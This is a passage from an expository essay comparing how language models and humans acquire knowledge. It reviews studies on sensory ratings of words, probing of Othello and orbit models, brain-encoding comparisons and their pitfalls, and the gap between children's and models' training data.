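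Numbers are their best example. Some deaf people communicate with their families through gestures they invented themselves, known as homesign. Elizabet Spaepen and colleagues (2011) studied adult homesigners in Nicaragua who lived among people who count and use money. The homesigners had no reliable gestures for exact numbers above three. When they tried to lay out as many objects as someone else had, they often got larger numbers slightly wrong.

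S.A. and S.O. also had trouble with number words, but could still do exact arithmetic with written digits. The obvious difference is that they had learned to count as children. So people may need number words, or a similar system of symbols, to learn exact arithmetic but not to keep using it. Varley and colleagues suggest that number words might help children learn exact arithmetic.

Lupyan and colleagues make a similar general reply to the brain scans. They argue that people develop specialised brain areas for a language's sounds and grammar as they become expert at it, so this separation in the adult brain doesn't show that the other abilities developed independently of language. *The Quo Vadis of the Relationship between Language and Large Language Models* (2023) raises the same objection against Mahowald and colleagues.

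Fedorenko and colleagues answer that the separation is already present in young children, who have distinct language areas by the age of four. But by then children have been learning language for years, and Fedorenko and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows what these areas do earlier, because toddlers are very hard to scan. Lupyan and colleagues' objection therefore stands, although it shows only that other abilities might depend on language during childhood.

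### Colour without sight and Helen Keller

People blind from birth show how much language can teach about something a person has never sensed. In 2021 the psychologists Judy Kim, Marina Bedny and their colleagues compared what blind and sighted adults know about colour. The blind adults were less likely to say that bananas are yellow. But both groups expected two bananas to be the same colour more often than two cars, and both expected stop signs to match because their colour has a purpose, so the blind adults had evidently learned general principles about colour as well as particular facts.

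Language must have supplied much of this knowledge, and Lupyan and colleagues recommend a review that draws parallels with what language models learn about the visual world. But blind people also pick up and peel bananas and ride in cars, so they use language to learn the colours of objects they already know in other ways. A text-only model has to learn about the objects themselves from text too, and experiments on models are needed to show whether it does.

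Helen Keller became deaf and blind after an illness at nineteen months, and later earned a university degree and wrote several books. But Chalmers points out that she still had touch and her bodily senses. By her own account, she first understood what words were when her teacher, Anne Sullivan, held one of her hands under a water pump and spelled "water" into the other.

Helen Keller shows that someone can learn most of what other people know with very little experience of sight or hearing. But she learned the word "water" while feeling water, so her case doesn't show that language is enough by itself.

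### From people to language models

Much of this evidence comes from single patients or very small groups, and the tests limit who can take part. Baldo and colleagues say they could never have explained a theory of mind task to the patients who did worst on their reasoning tests. A patient who passes such a task must have understood what to do, and so probably has some language left. Researchers can't easily rule out that this remaining language helped.

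A larger problem with applying the evidence to language models is that a language model isn't an artificial copy of the brain's language areas. Mahowald and colleagues compared the two when they defended the models of their time by pointing out that the language areas can't do mathematics either. But a language model learns from text about mathematics, medicine and other people's feelings, and nothing in its training limits it to what the language areas do.

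For the same reason, the model may not divide the work as the brain does. Lupyan and colleagues report that models form specialised circuits for tasks such as making verbs agree with nouns, and they expect a model to use quite different mechanisms to diagnose patients. They still think it would be a mistake to infer that its ability to diagnose is independent of language, since it learned medicine by reading. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* suggests that if models don't separate the two kinds of competence, developers may need new designs or training methods to separate them. Doing so would matter more for reproducing the process people use than for getting the same results.

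## What models learn about the world from text alone

A text-only model is trained on many descriptions of the colour and taste of tomatoes, but it has no sensory experience of them. Step 4 requires such a model to learn things that people learn largely through their senses and hands, and researchers have tested how much of this a model can learn from text.

Researchers have also trained small networks on only the moves of a board game or the positions of planets. These networks don't write prose, but they learn by the same kind of prediction as language models, and the researchers know exactly what there is to find in the data.

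### Asking and probing

The simplest way to find out what a model knows about smells is to ask it. Psychologists have had thousands of people rate words, for example by how strongly they experience the thing by smelling, from 0 (not at all) to 5 (greatly). A researcher can give a model much the same instructions and compare its ratings with the average human ones, usually by Spearman's rank correlation:

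$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here *n* is the number of words, and *d* is the difference between a word's place in the human order and in the model's. This form assumes no ties. Suppose people rank four words by smell as coffee, roses, tables, justice, and a model swaps coffee and roses. Two words are each one place out, so ρ is 1 − 12/60, or 0.8. Identical orders give 1, unrelated orders give about 0, and reversed orders give −1. Researchers can also ask people and the model how similar two things are, such as red and orange, and compare the answers.

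*Symbols and grounding in large language models* explains that if nobody can measure a difference between what text-only models and systems with senses have learned, there is little basis for saying that grounding matters to the question at hand. Agreement between models and people on ratings is limited evidence, though, because it doesn't show how the model arrived at its answers. The human ratings are also on the internet, so a model may have been trained on some of them.

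The second method, probing, uses the model's internal activity instead of its answers. Suppose a researcher runs a text-only model on the names of thousands of cities and records the activity at one layer for each name, as a list of numbers *h*. She then fits a simple formula to half of the cities,

$$\text{longitude} \approx w \cdot h + b$$

and tests it on the other half. The usual score is *R*², which is 1 if the formula is always right and 0 if it does no better than guessing the average longitude every time. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark (2024) recovered a recognisable map of the world from language models this way.

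A probe can also find information that the network never uses. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, add that several descriptions of a situation may be readable from the same activity, and a probe can't show which of them the network relies on. Probing is more convincing when researchers also change the activity and check that the output changes to match.

### Early results on colour, direction and sound

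Mostafa Abdou and colleagues (2021) compared the representations of colour words in text-only models with a chart that places colours by how similar they look to people. The two partly matched, more closely for warm colours than for cool ones. Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick (2022) showed models a few examples of what "left" meant in a grid drawn with typed characters, then tested them on "right", which was not in the examples. Small models failed, but the largest version of GPT-3 often succeeded.

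Raja Marjieh and colleagues (2024) asked GPT models to judge the similarity of colours, musical pitches, tastes and other sensations. The answers correlated with people's for all six kinds of sensation tested, and the models' colour judgements reproduced the colour wheel. This is striking because the wheel puts violet next to red, although they are at opposite ends of the spectrum. Lupyan and colleagues cite the study as evidence that models learn perceptual relationships from language.

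So text contains a good deal of information about how colours relate to one another, as blind people's knowledge of colour also suggests. But each of these studies covered only a few kinds of sensation, and none covered movement.

### Ratings of 4,442 words

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) made the most thorough comparison, in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*. They had four models rate about 4,442 English words, from "flower" to "justice", that people had already rated in two large projects with 829 and 3,500 participants. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM had trained only on text, while GPT-4 and Google's Gemini had also trained on images.

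The ratings covered 18 features of each word. Seven were fairly abstract, such as whether what the word names is good or bad, how exciting it is and how easy it is to picture. Six concerned the senses, including the sense of one's own body. Five concerned movement, such as how much people experience the thing through actions of the hand or foot. When Xu and colleagues asked the models how much they themselves experienced things, the models kept answering that they had no body, so the researchers asked how much human beings do instead.

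The models' ratings matched people's most closely on the abstract features. For good and bad, GPT-3.5's ratings correlated with the human averages at 0.90 and GPT-4's at 0.93. For hand and arm actions, GPT-4's correlation was only 0.66.

People disagree about such ratings too, so Xu and colleagues also compared single runs of each model with individual people. The table shows the number of features for which they found no good evidence that agreement between the model and a person was lower than agreement between two people.

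| Model | Trained on images | Abstract features (of 7) | Senses (of 6) | Movement (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Yes | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| GPT-3.5 | No | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini | Yes | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM | No | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Xu and colleagues then combined the features to see which words each model treats as similar. Pasta and roses both have a smell, for example, but pasta is more like noodles once you also count looks and taste. On this measure, the two OpenAI models were almost as human-like for sensory features as for abstract ones, but much less so for motor features. The Google models were much less human-like for sensory features than for abstract ones, but did no worse for motor features than for sensory ones. On average, the models do become less human-like from abstract to sensory to motor features, but the pattern differs between models.

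Xu and colleagues suggest that people write less about movement than about other things, or that knowledge of movement depends more on having moved. Both explanations are plausible. The questions are also hard to answer, since few people could say with confidence how much they experience a flower through actions of the torso. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* (Trott and Bergen, 2026) found that people agreed less about movement (an average correlation of 0.47 between one person and the rest) than about the senses (0.64). Xu and colleagues allowed for this disagreement by comparing the models with individual people, and the models still fell short.

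Ambiguous words are another complication, because a person rating "table" on its own could be thinking of furniture or of data. Trott and Bergen had people rate 112 ambiguous words in four sentences each, and found that ratings of words on their own largely reflect the most common meaning. GPT-4's ratings of the words in sentences matched people's reasonably well, so its ratings of a word changed with the sentence.

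### What images add

GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on most features, sometimes by a very large margin. An earlier version of the study, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023), reported that GPT-3.5's ratings of how much people experience things by sight had a correlation of 0.27 with human ratings, while GPT-4's had a correlation of 0.76. For actions of the foot and leg, the correlation rose only from 0.38 to 0.58.

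To test whether images were responsible, Xu and colleagues used the human ratings to measure how closely each feature is tied to sight. How easy something is to picture is closely tied to sight, for example, but taste is not. The models improved most on the features closest to sight. Closeness to sight accounted for about 70% of the variation in improvement between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but only 26% between PaLM and Gemini. The models also improved on touch, perhaps because things that look smooth often feel smooth.

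But training on images wasn't the only difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and OpenAI hasn't published enough detail to separate the causes. Xu and colleagues also report that DeepSeek-V3, a later model, performed about as well as GPT-4, and they take this as further support for their main finding. But DeepSeek-V3 is a text-only model, so its performance also suggests that better training on text can bring much of the improvement they attribute to images. Marjieh and colleagues also found that GPT-4's advantage over earlier models was not specific to visual judgments.

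A model that accepts images can also do badly. Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, tested GPT-4o-mini, a small multimodal model from 2024. Its ratings for sight correlated at −0.08 with people's, which is no better than chance. After they trained it further on human ratings of 2,358 English words, its correlations on the evaluation words rose above 0.8 for seven of the 11 sensory and motor features, but only to 0.56 for taste.

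A few thousand ratings can't teach a model what thousands of other things look and feel like, so GPT-4o-mini probably had much of this information already and learned to express it on the rating scale. Consistent with this, Wu and colleagues found that a version trained on Dutch words got better at rating English ones. It also got better at rating movement, even though its training covered only the senses. But training on questions and answers about the senses hardly improved the ratings. A low score may therefore partly measure how well a model handles the rating task, and a model with a high score may not use the same knowledge as well in other tasks.

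Images are only one kind of sensory input. Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025), in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, want researchers to build models that also learn from sound and smell, to see whether each sense adds anything to what language and sight provide. They also ask how much sensory information language already contains. If it contains a lot, a text-only model has more access to sensory information than its name suggests.

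### What comes to mind unprompted

A rating question specifies which feature the model should consider. People don't need this prompt, because many associations come to mind when they hear a word. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) therefore tested 21 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, on two kinds of task that psychologists had used with people.

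In the first, the models rated 751 nouns on 14 features, such as colour, emotion and morality. The best model's ratings had an average correlation of 0.76 with people's ratings, compared with an estimated 0.89 between two groups of people. Larger models generally did better.

In the second, the models listed four properties or situations associated with each of 293 abstract nouns. For "art", a person might mention a painting, a concert or a feeling of awe. The researchers sorted the answers into categories, such as senses and movement, emotions and inner states, social matters, and word association. They checked whether models and people used the same categories for the same words. The best correlation between models and people was 0.37, compared with about 0.97 between groups of people, and larger models weren't reliably better. The models gave more word associations and fewer emotions and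 inner states than people did, and their answers were much more like one another's than like people's.

The people in this experiment answered about German words, while the models received English translations, which could explain a little of the gap. But another experiment with a different list of words gave nearly the same result (0.33 against 0.91). A language model sorted most of the answers, and the scores hardly changed when the researchers re-sorted some of them by hand.

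Chlapanis and colleagues also found internal features in Google's Gemma models that track dimensions such as "social" and "sensorimotor". When they strengthened one of these features, the model listed more properties of that kind. So the models have the information and can use it, but they don't mention it as people do. Their profile of abilities therefore differs from people's, even where the results on direct questions are close. Post-training may contribute to this difference, since developers train assistants to give informative answers, and "a feeling of awe" may not seem informative.

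### A board inside a network

Ratings show what models know about words, but not whether a network that learns only from sequences builds anything like a picture of the situation those sequences describe. Kenneth Li and colleagues tested this with the board game Othello in *Emergent World Representations* (2022). Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board, and each new disc flips any line of opposing discs that it traps. A disc can therefore flip many times, but the list of moves doesn't record the flips.

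Othello-GPT is a small transformer of the same general type as a language model. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square on which a player can place a disc (four squares are full from the start). It learned from lists of legal but random moves, without being given the rules or a picture of the board. It started with no information about which squares were neighbours. There are far too many possible games to memorise, yet after training it almost always predicted a legal move.

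Li and colleagues then trained a probe to read from the network's activity whether each square was empty, black or white, and the probe was right about 98% of the time. They also altered the activity so that the probe read one disc as the other colour. The network's predictions changed to moves that would be legal on the altered board, even when no real game could have produced that board. This is good evidence that the network was using an internal representation of the board to predict moves.

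Li's probe was a small neural network, and a simple formula like the one for longitude did much worse. Neel Nanda and colleagues explained why in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023). Othello-GPT represents each disc as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. A simple probe works well when trained to detect this distinction. So a probe can miss something the network represents if the researcher uses different categories.

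In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the experiment with seven language models, including Llama-2 and Qwen2.5. They recovered the board with up to 99% accuracy and found that the models had learned very similar features of it.

Vafa and colleagues tested whether a network that has learned Othello uses the board when it learns something new. They invented small tasks in which every board had a label of 0 or 1, trained the network on a few examples and looked at how it labelled other games. A network that uses the board should give the same label to two games that reach the same position by different moves. Having learned Othello did not help the network on these tasks. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the transformer that had learned Othello scored 0.70 at labelling identical positions the same way, and an untrained one scored 0.71. At telling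 different positions apart, the trained one scored 0.62 and the untrained one 0.84.

Some networks seemed to keep only as much of the board as they needed to find legal moves. When Vafa and colleagues trained networks to draw the whole board, the drawings often contained mistakes, but the legal moves on the mistaken board were frequently the same as on the real one. This is consistent with the probing results, because a network can represent the board and use it to choose moves without being able to use it for every question about the game.

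### Routes without a map

Keyon Vafa and other colleagues had found a similar problem in 2024 with a network trained on taxi journeys in Manhattan. Each journey was listed as a start, a destination and then a series of compass directions, such as north, east or south-west. Given a start and a destination, the network produced valid routes nearly every time, which suggests that it had learned the street plan.

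The researchers then reconstructed the map that the network's routes implied. It included streets that don't exist, some of which ran over others at impossible angles. The errors also mattered in practice. When the researchers closed 1% of the streets, the share of the network's routes that were valid fell from nearly 100% to 67%, whereas a driver with a good map can find a way round a closed road.

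### Orbits without gravity

The clearest case of good prediction from the wrong model comes from astronomy. In the seventeenth century Johannes Kepler worked out that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions very accurately. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between the sun and each planet,

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two masses, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. Newton's law also covers falling apples, tides and the paths of rockets, and Kepler's ellipses don't.

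Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million weights on ten million simulated solar systems. Its predictions of where the planets would go next were almost perfect, with an *R*² above 0.9999. They then gave it some examples of the forces on the planets and trained it to predict the rest, which should be easy for a network that already works with forces. It did badly. When they searched for the formula that best described its answers, they got a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. One was

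$$F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$$

which doesn't mention distance at all. A comparison model that received the planets' true masses, positions and velocities led to Newton's law every time.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to how the network's data was formatted. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and made each interval a separate token, so the network had to learn which positions were close together. It learned this only roughly, and without accurate distances it had little chance of finding a law that depends on distance. Liu and colleagues instead used ordinary numbers for the coordinates, and added small random errors to the positions during training so that the network learned to tolerate errors in its own predictions.

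Their network predicted orbits well, but it did so by fitting an ellipse, as Kepler did, rather than by calculating the force, as Newton did. When the network was given 100 past positions, probes recovered the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly (*R*² of about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). Even the 0.9 overstates how well the network represented force, because all the suns in this simulation had the same strength of gravity. The force therefore depended only on where the planet was, so a probe could recover some of it from the position alone.

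Liu and colleagues then let the network see only the last two positions, which are too few to fit an ellipse to directly. They are enough for Newton's method, because over a short time Δ*t* the next position is roughly

$$\vec{r}_{t+1} \approx 2\vec{r}_t - \vec{r}_{t-1} - \frac{GM\,\vec{r}_t}{|\vec{r}_t|^3}\,\Delta t^2$$

where *M* is the mass of the sun. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last one bends it towards the sun. With this restriction, the probe recovered the force with an *R*² of about 0.999. But the network's predictions were *less* accurate than those of the ellipse-fitter, because a small error in one of two positions does more harm than a small error in one of a hundred.

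Anyone who judged the two networks by their predictions would therefore choose the one that hadn't found the force. The difference should show if, for example, a comet struck a planet and changed its speed. Once it had two positions from after the collision, the Newtonian method would be using the right speed, while a network that fits one ellipse to the last hundred positions would still be relying mostly on positions from the old orbit.

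This makes good prediction weaker evidence of a human-like grasp of the subject, and step 4 relies on that inference if it concerns process. Language models may not all be like the orbit network, because they learn from far more varied text, including physics textbooks that state Newton's law, and one method that fits many subjects may predict that text better than a separate trick for each. But a model that can recite the law might still predict a particular orbit in some other way, so we can't tell from the recitation whether it uses the law.

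## Comparisons of language models with recorded brain activity

To test whether a language model works the way people do, researchers give the same text to the model and to people, then check whether the model's internal activity predicts the people's brain activity. The results are relevant to step 4 if that step is read as claiming that a model's abilities both match a person's and come from the same process.

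### How researchers score a model against a brain

In one widely used dataset, nine people read 96 short passages in a scanner, one sentence at a time, for a total of 384 sentences. The scanner used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks the changes in blood oxygen that follow brain activity. It divides the brain into small blocks called voxels and gives a reading for each. Researchers compare a model with these readings as follows:

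1. They run the model on the same passages and record its activity at one layer for each sentence, as a list of numbers *x*. For GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2, the list has 1,600 numbers.
2. For each voxel, they use most of the sentences to find weights *w* that turn *x* into the voxel's reading *y*.
3. They use those weights to predict the readings for the remaining sentences.
4. They calculate the correlation *r* between the predicted and the real readings.

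With 1,600 weights and fewer than 400 sentences, an ordinary regression could fit the data perfectly by accident. Researchers therefore usually use ridge regression, which penalises large weights. It minimises

$$\sum_i (y_i - w \cdot x_i)^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$$

where a larger λ means a stronger penalty.

No model could predict the readings perfectly, because the scanner is noisy and people's brains differ. So researchers also measure how well other people's readings predict a given person's, and call this the noise ceiling. They divide the model's correlation by the ceiling to get a normalised score, so a correlation of 0.3 with a ceiling of 0.4 gives 0.75. A model that scores 1 predicts a person's readings as well as other people's readings do, which may still leave much of the activity unexplained.

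A high score also doesn't show why the predictions succeed. If longer sentences produce stronger readings, a program that only counts words will predict those readings to some extent. A language model's activity also reflects sentence length, so the regression can succeed partly by using length alone.

### The first results

Martin Schrimpf and colleagues (2021) tested how well 43 language models predicted three sets of brain recordings. GPT-2 XL did best, and in one dataset it reached the noise ceiling, the estimated highest score possible given the noise in the recordings. Models that were better at predicting the next word also tended to predict the recordings better, so Schrimpf's team suggested that the brain's language system may be built for prediction. Untrained networks with random weights also scored well, which some researchers took to mean that the transformer design is itself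 brain-like.

Ariel Goldstein and colleagues (2022) used electrodes on the surface of the brain, which track activity much faster than fMRI can. Nine epilepsy patients, who had the electrodes as part of their treatment, listened to a half-hour podcast. GPT-2's representation of a word helped predict their brain activity even before the speaker said the word. The team concluded that brains and language models both continually predict the next word, register surprise when the prediction is wrong, and represent a word differently in different contexts.

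The activity before a word suggests that the brain is predicting it, but there is another possible explanation. Neighbouring words are related, so after "a cup of", a model's representation of "tea" may match the listener's brain activity because the brain is still processing "cup", even if it isn't predicting anything.

### Sentence length and badly divided data

Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, reanalysed Schrimpf's three datasets and found a serious flaw in the third step of the method. Schrimpf's team had chosen the test sentences at random, so most of them came from passages that also contained training sentences. Brain readings taken close together resemble each other whatever the person is reading. The regression could therefore predict the readings well just from which passage a sentence belonged to.

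To show how much this mattered, Feghhi and colleagues built a predictor that contained no information about language, only which readings came from the same passage and how close together they were. With randomly chosen test sentences, it predicted brain activity better than GPT-2 XL in both experiments of the main fMRI dataset and accounted for about 82% and 63% of the variation that GPT-2 XL had explained.

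They then repeated the analysis with whole passages held back for testing. The untrained network now did nothing to improve predictions of brain activity beyond what sentence length and position in the passage provided, so that dataset no longer offers evidence that the transformer design is brain-like. Trained GPT-2 XL did better, but length, position and a fixed list of numbers for each word explained most of its score. The small remainder came from the sense of a word in context and the structure of the sentence.

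Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues extended the analysis to more models and methods in *Illusions of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Brains* (2025). Position and the rate at which words arrived predicted brain activity about as well as trained models did. The link between next-word prediction and brain scores also disappeared in Schrimpf's data when the test sentences came from separate passages.

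The neuroscientist Samuel Nastase accepts these corrections but warns against applying them to the whole field. In a review of the paper (*Open reviews*, 2025), he points out that many other studies, including Goldstein's, kept their test data separate. He worked on several of these studies and says that his selection is biased. He adds that Schrimpf's datasets had only five to ten people each, and that another team found the link between next-word prediction and brain scores in fMRI recordings of about 100 people. So Schrimpf's data don't support some of his team's best-known conclusions, but those conclusions could still be true.

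Other studies suggest that something specific to language remains. *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* reports that the correlations remain when researchers greatly shorten the lists of numbers, and that they appear only with models trained on human language. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) found that models predict brain activity in people listening to stories in Mandarin, English and French. But a layer's match to the brain did not track how well it predicted words or how much it compressed information. The match may therefore come mainly from word meanings, which a brain and a model could both represent while processing sentences quite differently.

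*Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (Jia, 2026) reports the most negative result, in which none of 146 comparisons passed a demanding series of tests. Among other requirements, a model had to predict brain activity better than controls such as random numbers and its own activity shifted in time. But only 35 of 414 raw prediction scores were positive, whereas most studies find positive scores easily, so the analysis may have been poor at detecting any match. In one of the three main datasets, even comparisons between people's brain activity failed a test for resemblance. The result is a good reason to use stronger controls, but it is weak evidence that the match other studies report isn't real.

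### Alignment levels off early in training

Schrimpf later helped lead a study with stricter methods. In *From Language to Cognition*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) tested their models on entirely different stories or topics from those used to fit the regression, which halved the raw score in one dataset. They followed eight Pythia models, with 14 million to 6.9 billion weights, and measured each at 34 points during training on about 300 billion tokens.

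Brain scores hardly changed for the first 128 million tokens, then rose sharply and levelled off between 2 and 8 billion. Scores on grammar tests followed a similar curve, while scores on tests of world knowledge, physical common sense and social reasoning kept rising long afterwards. The match with the brain therefore followed formal competence (grammar) much more closely than functional competence (knowledge and reasoning). *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) found that, as models train, they come to predict activity in the left side of the brain better than in the right, and that this difference emerges along with formal competence but not with arithmetic.

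So the abilities in question kept improving after the models had stopped becoming more brain-like. But this doesn't show that models reason differently from people, because AlKhamissi and colleagues compared the models mainly with the brain's language network, which does little of people's reasoning. They recommend also comparing models with the brain areas that people use for difficult problems and for thinking about other minds. The largest model they tested was much smaller than today's leading models.

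It is also unclear how closely formal competence and brain scores depend on each other. In *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026), researchers trained models to predict brain activity poorly while keeping their ability to model text. These models did worse on linguistic tests than comparison models, so the information that predicts brain activity seems useful for language. But *Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding* (2026) found that compressing models damaged their command of syntax and word forms without consistently lowering their brain scores.

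AlKhamissi and colleagues also compared the models' predictions with the reading times of 180 people. Early in training, the words that a model predicted poorly tended to slow readers down. This match weakened as the models became better than people at predicting text. A model that has been trained on far more text than any person has read may easily predict a name or technical term that makes a human reader pause. Further training on the same task can therefore make a model better at prediction but less similar to human readers.

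### Whether networks converge on one picture of the world

Minyoung Huh and colleagues (2024) proposed that neural networks represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they improve, even when some are trained on text and others on images. Their Platonic representation hypothesis attributes this to the fact that the same world produced both kinds of data, so a network that models either kind well enough should recover the same underlying structure. If this is right, and brains also represent that structure, a text-only model could come to represent the world much as people do.

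To test this, Huh's team took photographs with captions and gave the photographs to vision networks and the captions to language models. They then checked whether both kinds of network treated the same items as similar. Let *V*ᵢ be the *k* photographs that the vision network represents as most like photograph *i*, and *L*ᵢ the *k* items whose captions the language model represents as most like caption *i*. For *n* items, the score is

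$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|V_i \cap L_i|}{k}$$

Suppose that *k* is 3 and the item is a wine glass. If the vision network's closest matches are a vase, a jug and a bottle, and the language model's are a vase, a bottle and a corkscrew, the two lists share two of three matches and the item scores 0.67.

Better language models had higher scores, as the hypothesis predicts. But the best score was only about 0.16, and Huh's team left open whether this reflects strong agreement obscured by noise or large remaining differences. People who could see the photographs also wrote the captions, so some of the agreement could reflect what people notice and mention.

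The brain studies give limited support to the idea that better networks also converge with people. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) concludes that brain scores tend to rise with a model's size and performance, but that neither fully explains them. *Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding* found that models with 3 billion weights match those with 7 to 14 billion. Larger models also produce longer lists of numbers, which give a regression more variables to fit. When *Vectors from Larger Language Models Predict Human Reading Time and fMRI Data* (2025) controlled for this, larger models predicted both reading times and brain activity less well than smaller ones.

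Similar scores can also hide differences between models. *Only Brains Align with Brains* compared many vision models with recordings of people watching videos, and very different models appeared equally brain-like on the usual measure. A stricter test looked at how closely activity in each visual area of a person's brain resembles activity in the other areas. This pattern is very stable from person to person, but even the top-ranked models often failed to reproduce it.

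Convergence also concerns which things a system treats as alike, and two systems can treat the same things as alike but reason differently. A person and a model might both represent a glass as similar to a vase, yet use different methods to work out whether either will break if dropped.

### Porcelain and computers

Guest, Scharfenberg and van Rooij (2025), in *Modern Alchemy*, object to the practice of inferring a shared mechanism from correlations. They compare it with two historical attempts at copying. In one, Europeans spent centuries trying to make Chinese porcelain and could judge an attempt by its properties, such as whiteness and translucency. The more properties matched, the more reason they had to think they had made the same substance.

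Computers can perform the same tasks through different mechanisms. In the late 1960s, the Soviet Union and its allies began copying IBM's System/360 computers so they could run IBM's software. They succeeded within a few years, although some of their machines had very different internal designs. Guest and colleagues add that a cheap single-board computer and a laptop can play the same video on different hardware, while two identical laptops can show completely different pixels because their owners are doing different things. They argue that if the mind is a computer, correlations are "utterly misleading" as evidence of how it works.

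Their argument is a good reply to anyone who infers a shared process directly from a high brain score. It applies particularly well to someone who, like the newcomer, starts by comparing people to machines, because multiple realisability means that different mechanisms can produce the same ability.

But "utterly misleading" is too strong. The two laptops differ because they are running different programs, while brain studies give the person and the model the same text. If an engineer gave two computers the same task and their internal activity matched step by step, across thousands of new cases and after ruling out simpler explanations, this would be some evidence that they used similar methods. Existing brain scores are much weaker evidence, because the regression can use any combination of the model's activity that helps predict the brain recordings. Researchers can make a stronger case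 by changing a model's activity and checking the effect, as they did with Othello-GPT, but they have far fewer ways to do this safely in people.

### Weights, synapses and electricity

Artificial neural networks are named after the brain but have only a slight physical resemblance to it. Popescu-Belis (2026), in *Conversational Agents and the Understanding of Human Language*, finds no strong analogy between a transformer and a brain beyond simple units that pass activity along weighted connections. Neurons communicate mainly by brief electrical pulses and are connected by many types of synapses, while a unit in a transformer just calculates a number. David Beniaguev and colleagues (2021) needed an artificial network of five to eight layers to imitate a detailed simulation of one neuron from the cortex, the brain's outer layer.

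Comparing a language model with a human brain by counting parts is misleading. The brain has roughly 86 billion neurons and, by a common estimate, 100 trillion synapses. A language model with a trillion weights would have one weight for every hundred synapses, but it doesn't follow that the model has 1% of a person's abilities, or that a model a hundred times larger would have all of them. Even within the brain, the number of neurons in a region is a poor guide to how much that region contributes to reasoning, since about four-fifths of the brain's neurons are in the cerebellum, which is best known for coordinating movement.

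Popescu-Belis notes that training a large model takes gigawatt-hours, while a brain uses less than one kilowatt-hour a day, and calls this a millionfold difference. Since a gigawatt-hour is a million kilowatt-hours, that ratio compares a model's entire training with about one day of a brain's life. A brain that runs on 20 watts uses about 3,500 kilowatt-hours in its first twenty years, so one gigawatt-hour of training is about 285 times as much. Developers can then copy the trained model for millions of users, whereas each person has to learn separately. The brain's figure also leaves out the evolution that shaped it.

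The brain is still very efficient compared with digital computers. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues, 2026) attributes part of the difference to digital computers having to simulate a neural network, while the brain's physical material does the computing directly. It also points out that living things learn on many time scales, from seconds to years. A language model can follow an explanation within a conversation, but its weights change only during training.

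## How models and children learn

A child learns to talk while she is learning to walk, share toys and open doors, and her brain keeps changing throughout her life. Developers train a language model on an enormous amount of text and then usually stop changing its weights. Critics of step 4 argue that such different training should produce different abilities. A fluent person has many other abilities partly because of how she learned language, and a model that learned it differently may lack them.

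### The amount of text

Children hear between 2 and 7 million words a year, according to an estimate cited in *Increasing The Performance of Cognitively Inspired Data-Efficient Language Models* (2023). At the higher rate, a child has heard about 90 million words by the age of 13, which researchers usually round to 100 million. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) gives a range of 50 to 200 million. Individual children vary even more. Frank (2023) estimates in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* that a child who hears very little talk may get only 6 million words by the age of five, while a keen reader of twenty may have taken in 400 million.

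Developers of large models now use 10 trillion tokens or more. One family of models went from 7 trillion to 18 trillion, according to *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026). Yann LeCun put the typical figure at 30 trillion tokens, or about 20 trillion words, in a lecture at Brown University (LeCun (2026) showed the sums on a slide). Taking the low end for the model,

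$$\frac{10^{13}\ \text{tokens}}{10^{8}\ \text{words}} = 100{,}000$$

Tokens are a little shorter than words, so the true ratio for 10 trillion tokens is nearer 77,000. With LeCun's figure it is 200,000.

This ratio overstates how much text it takes to become fluent. GPT-3 wrote passable prose after some 500 billion tokens, by Frank's count, which is about 5,000 times as much language as a child gets. Much of the text beyond that teaches a large model other things, such as law, chemistry and dozens of languages. But 5,000 times is still a lot more, and Frank points out that even a child who hears very little language can learn the rules of a new board game at school.

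The gap matters for step 4. People read so much less than a model trains on that when they answer a question that is new to them, they must usually have worked it out. A model may have trained on a thousand similar questions, so the same answer from it is weaker evidence of a general ability.

### Evolution and eyesight

One reply is that evolution gives babies a head start. Some researchers think it has given infants basic knowledge of objects, people and events, while others think it has only shaped how they learn. Frank says that either would be a large head start. The size of the human genome limits how detailed it can be. The genome has about 3 billion letters of four kinds, which is at most 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes, and it also has to specify the rest of the body. That leaves little room for facts about the world, so evolution probably contributed mostly a good way of learning.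 This explains why children need less text, but it doesn't make the model more like them, because the model starts with random weights and has to get from text whatever a baby gets from her genes.

LeCun's reply is that children do get a lot of data, but through their eyes. His slide compares the two like this:

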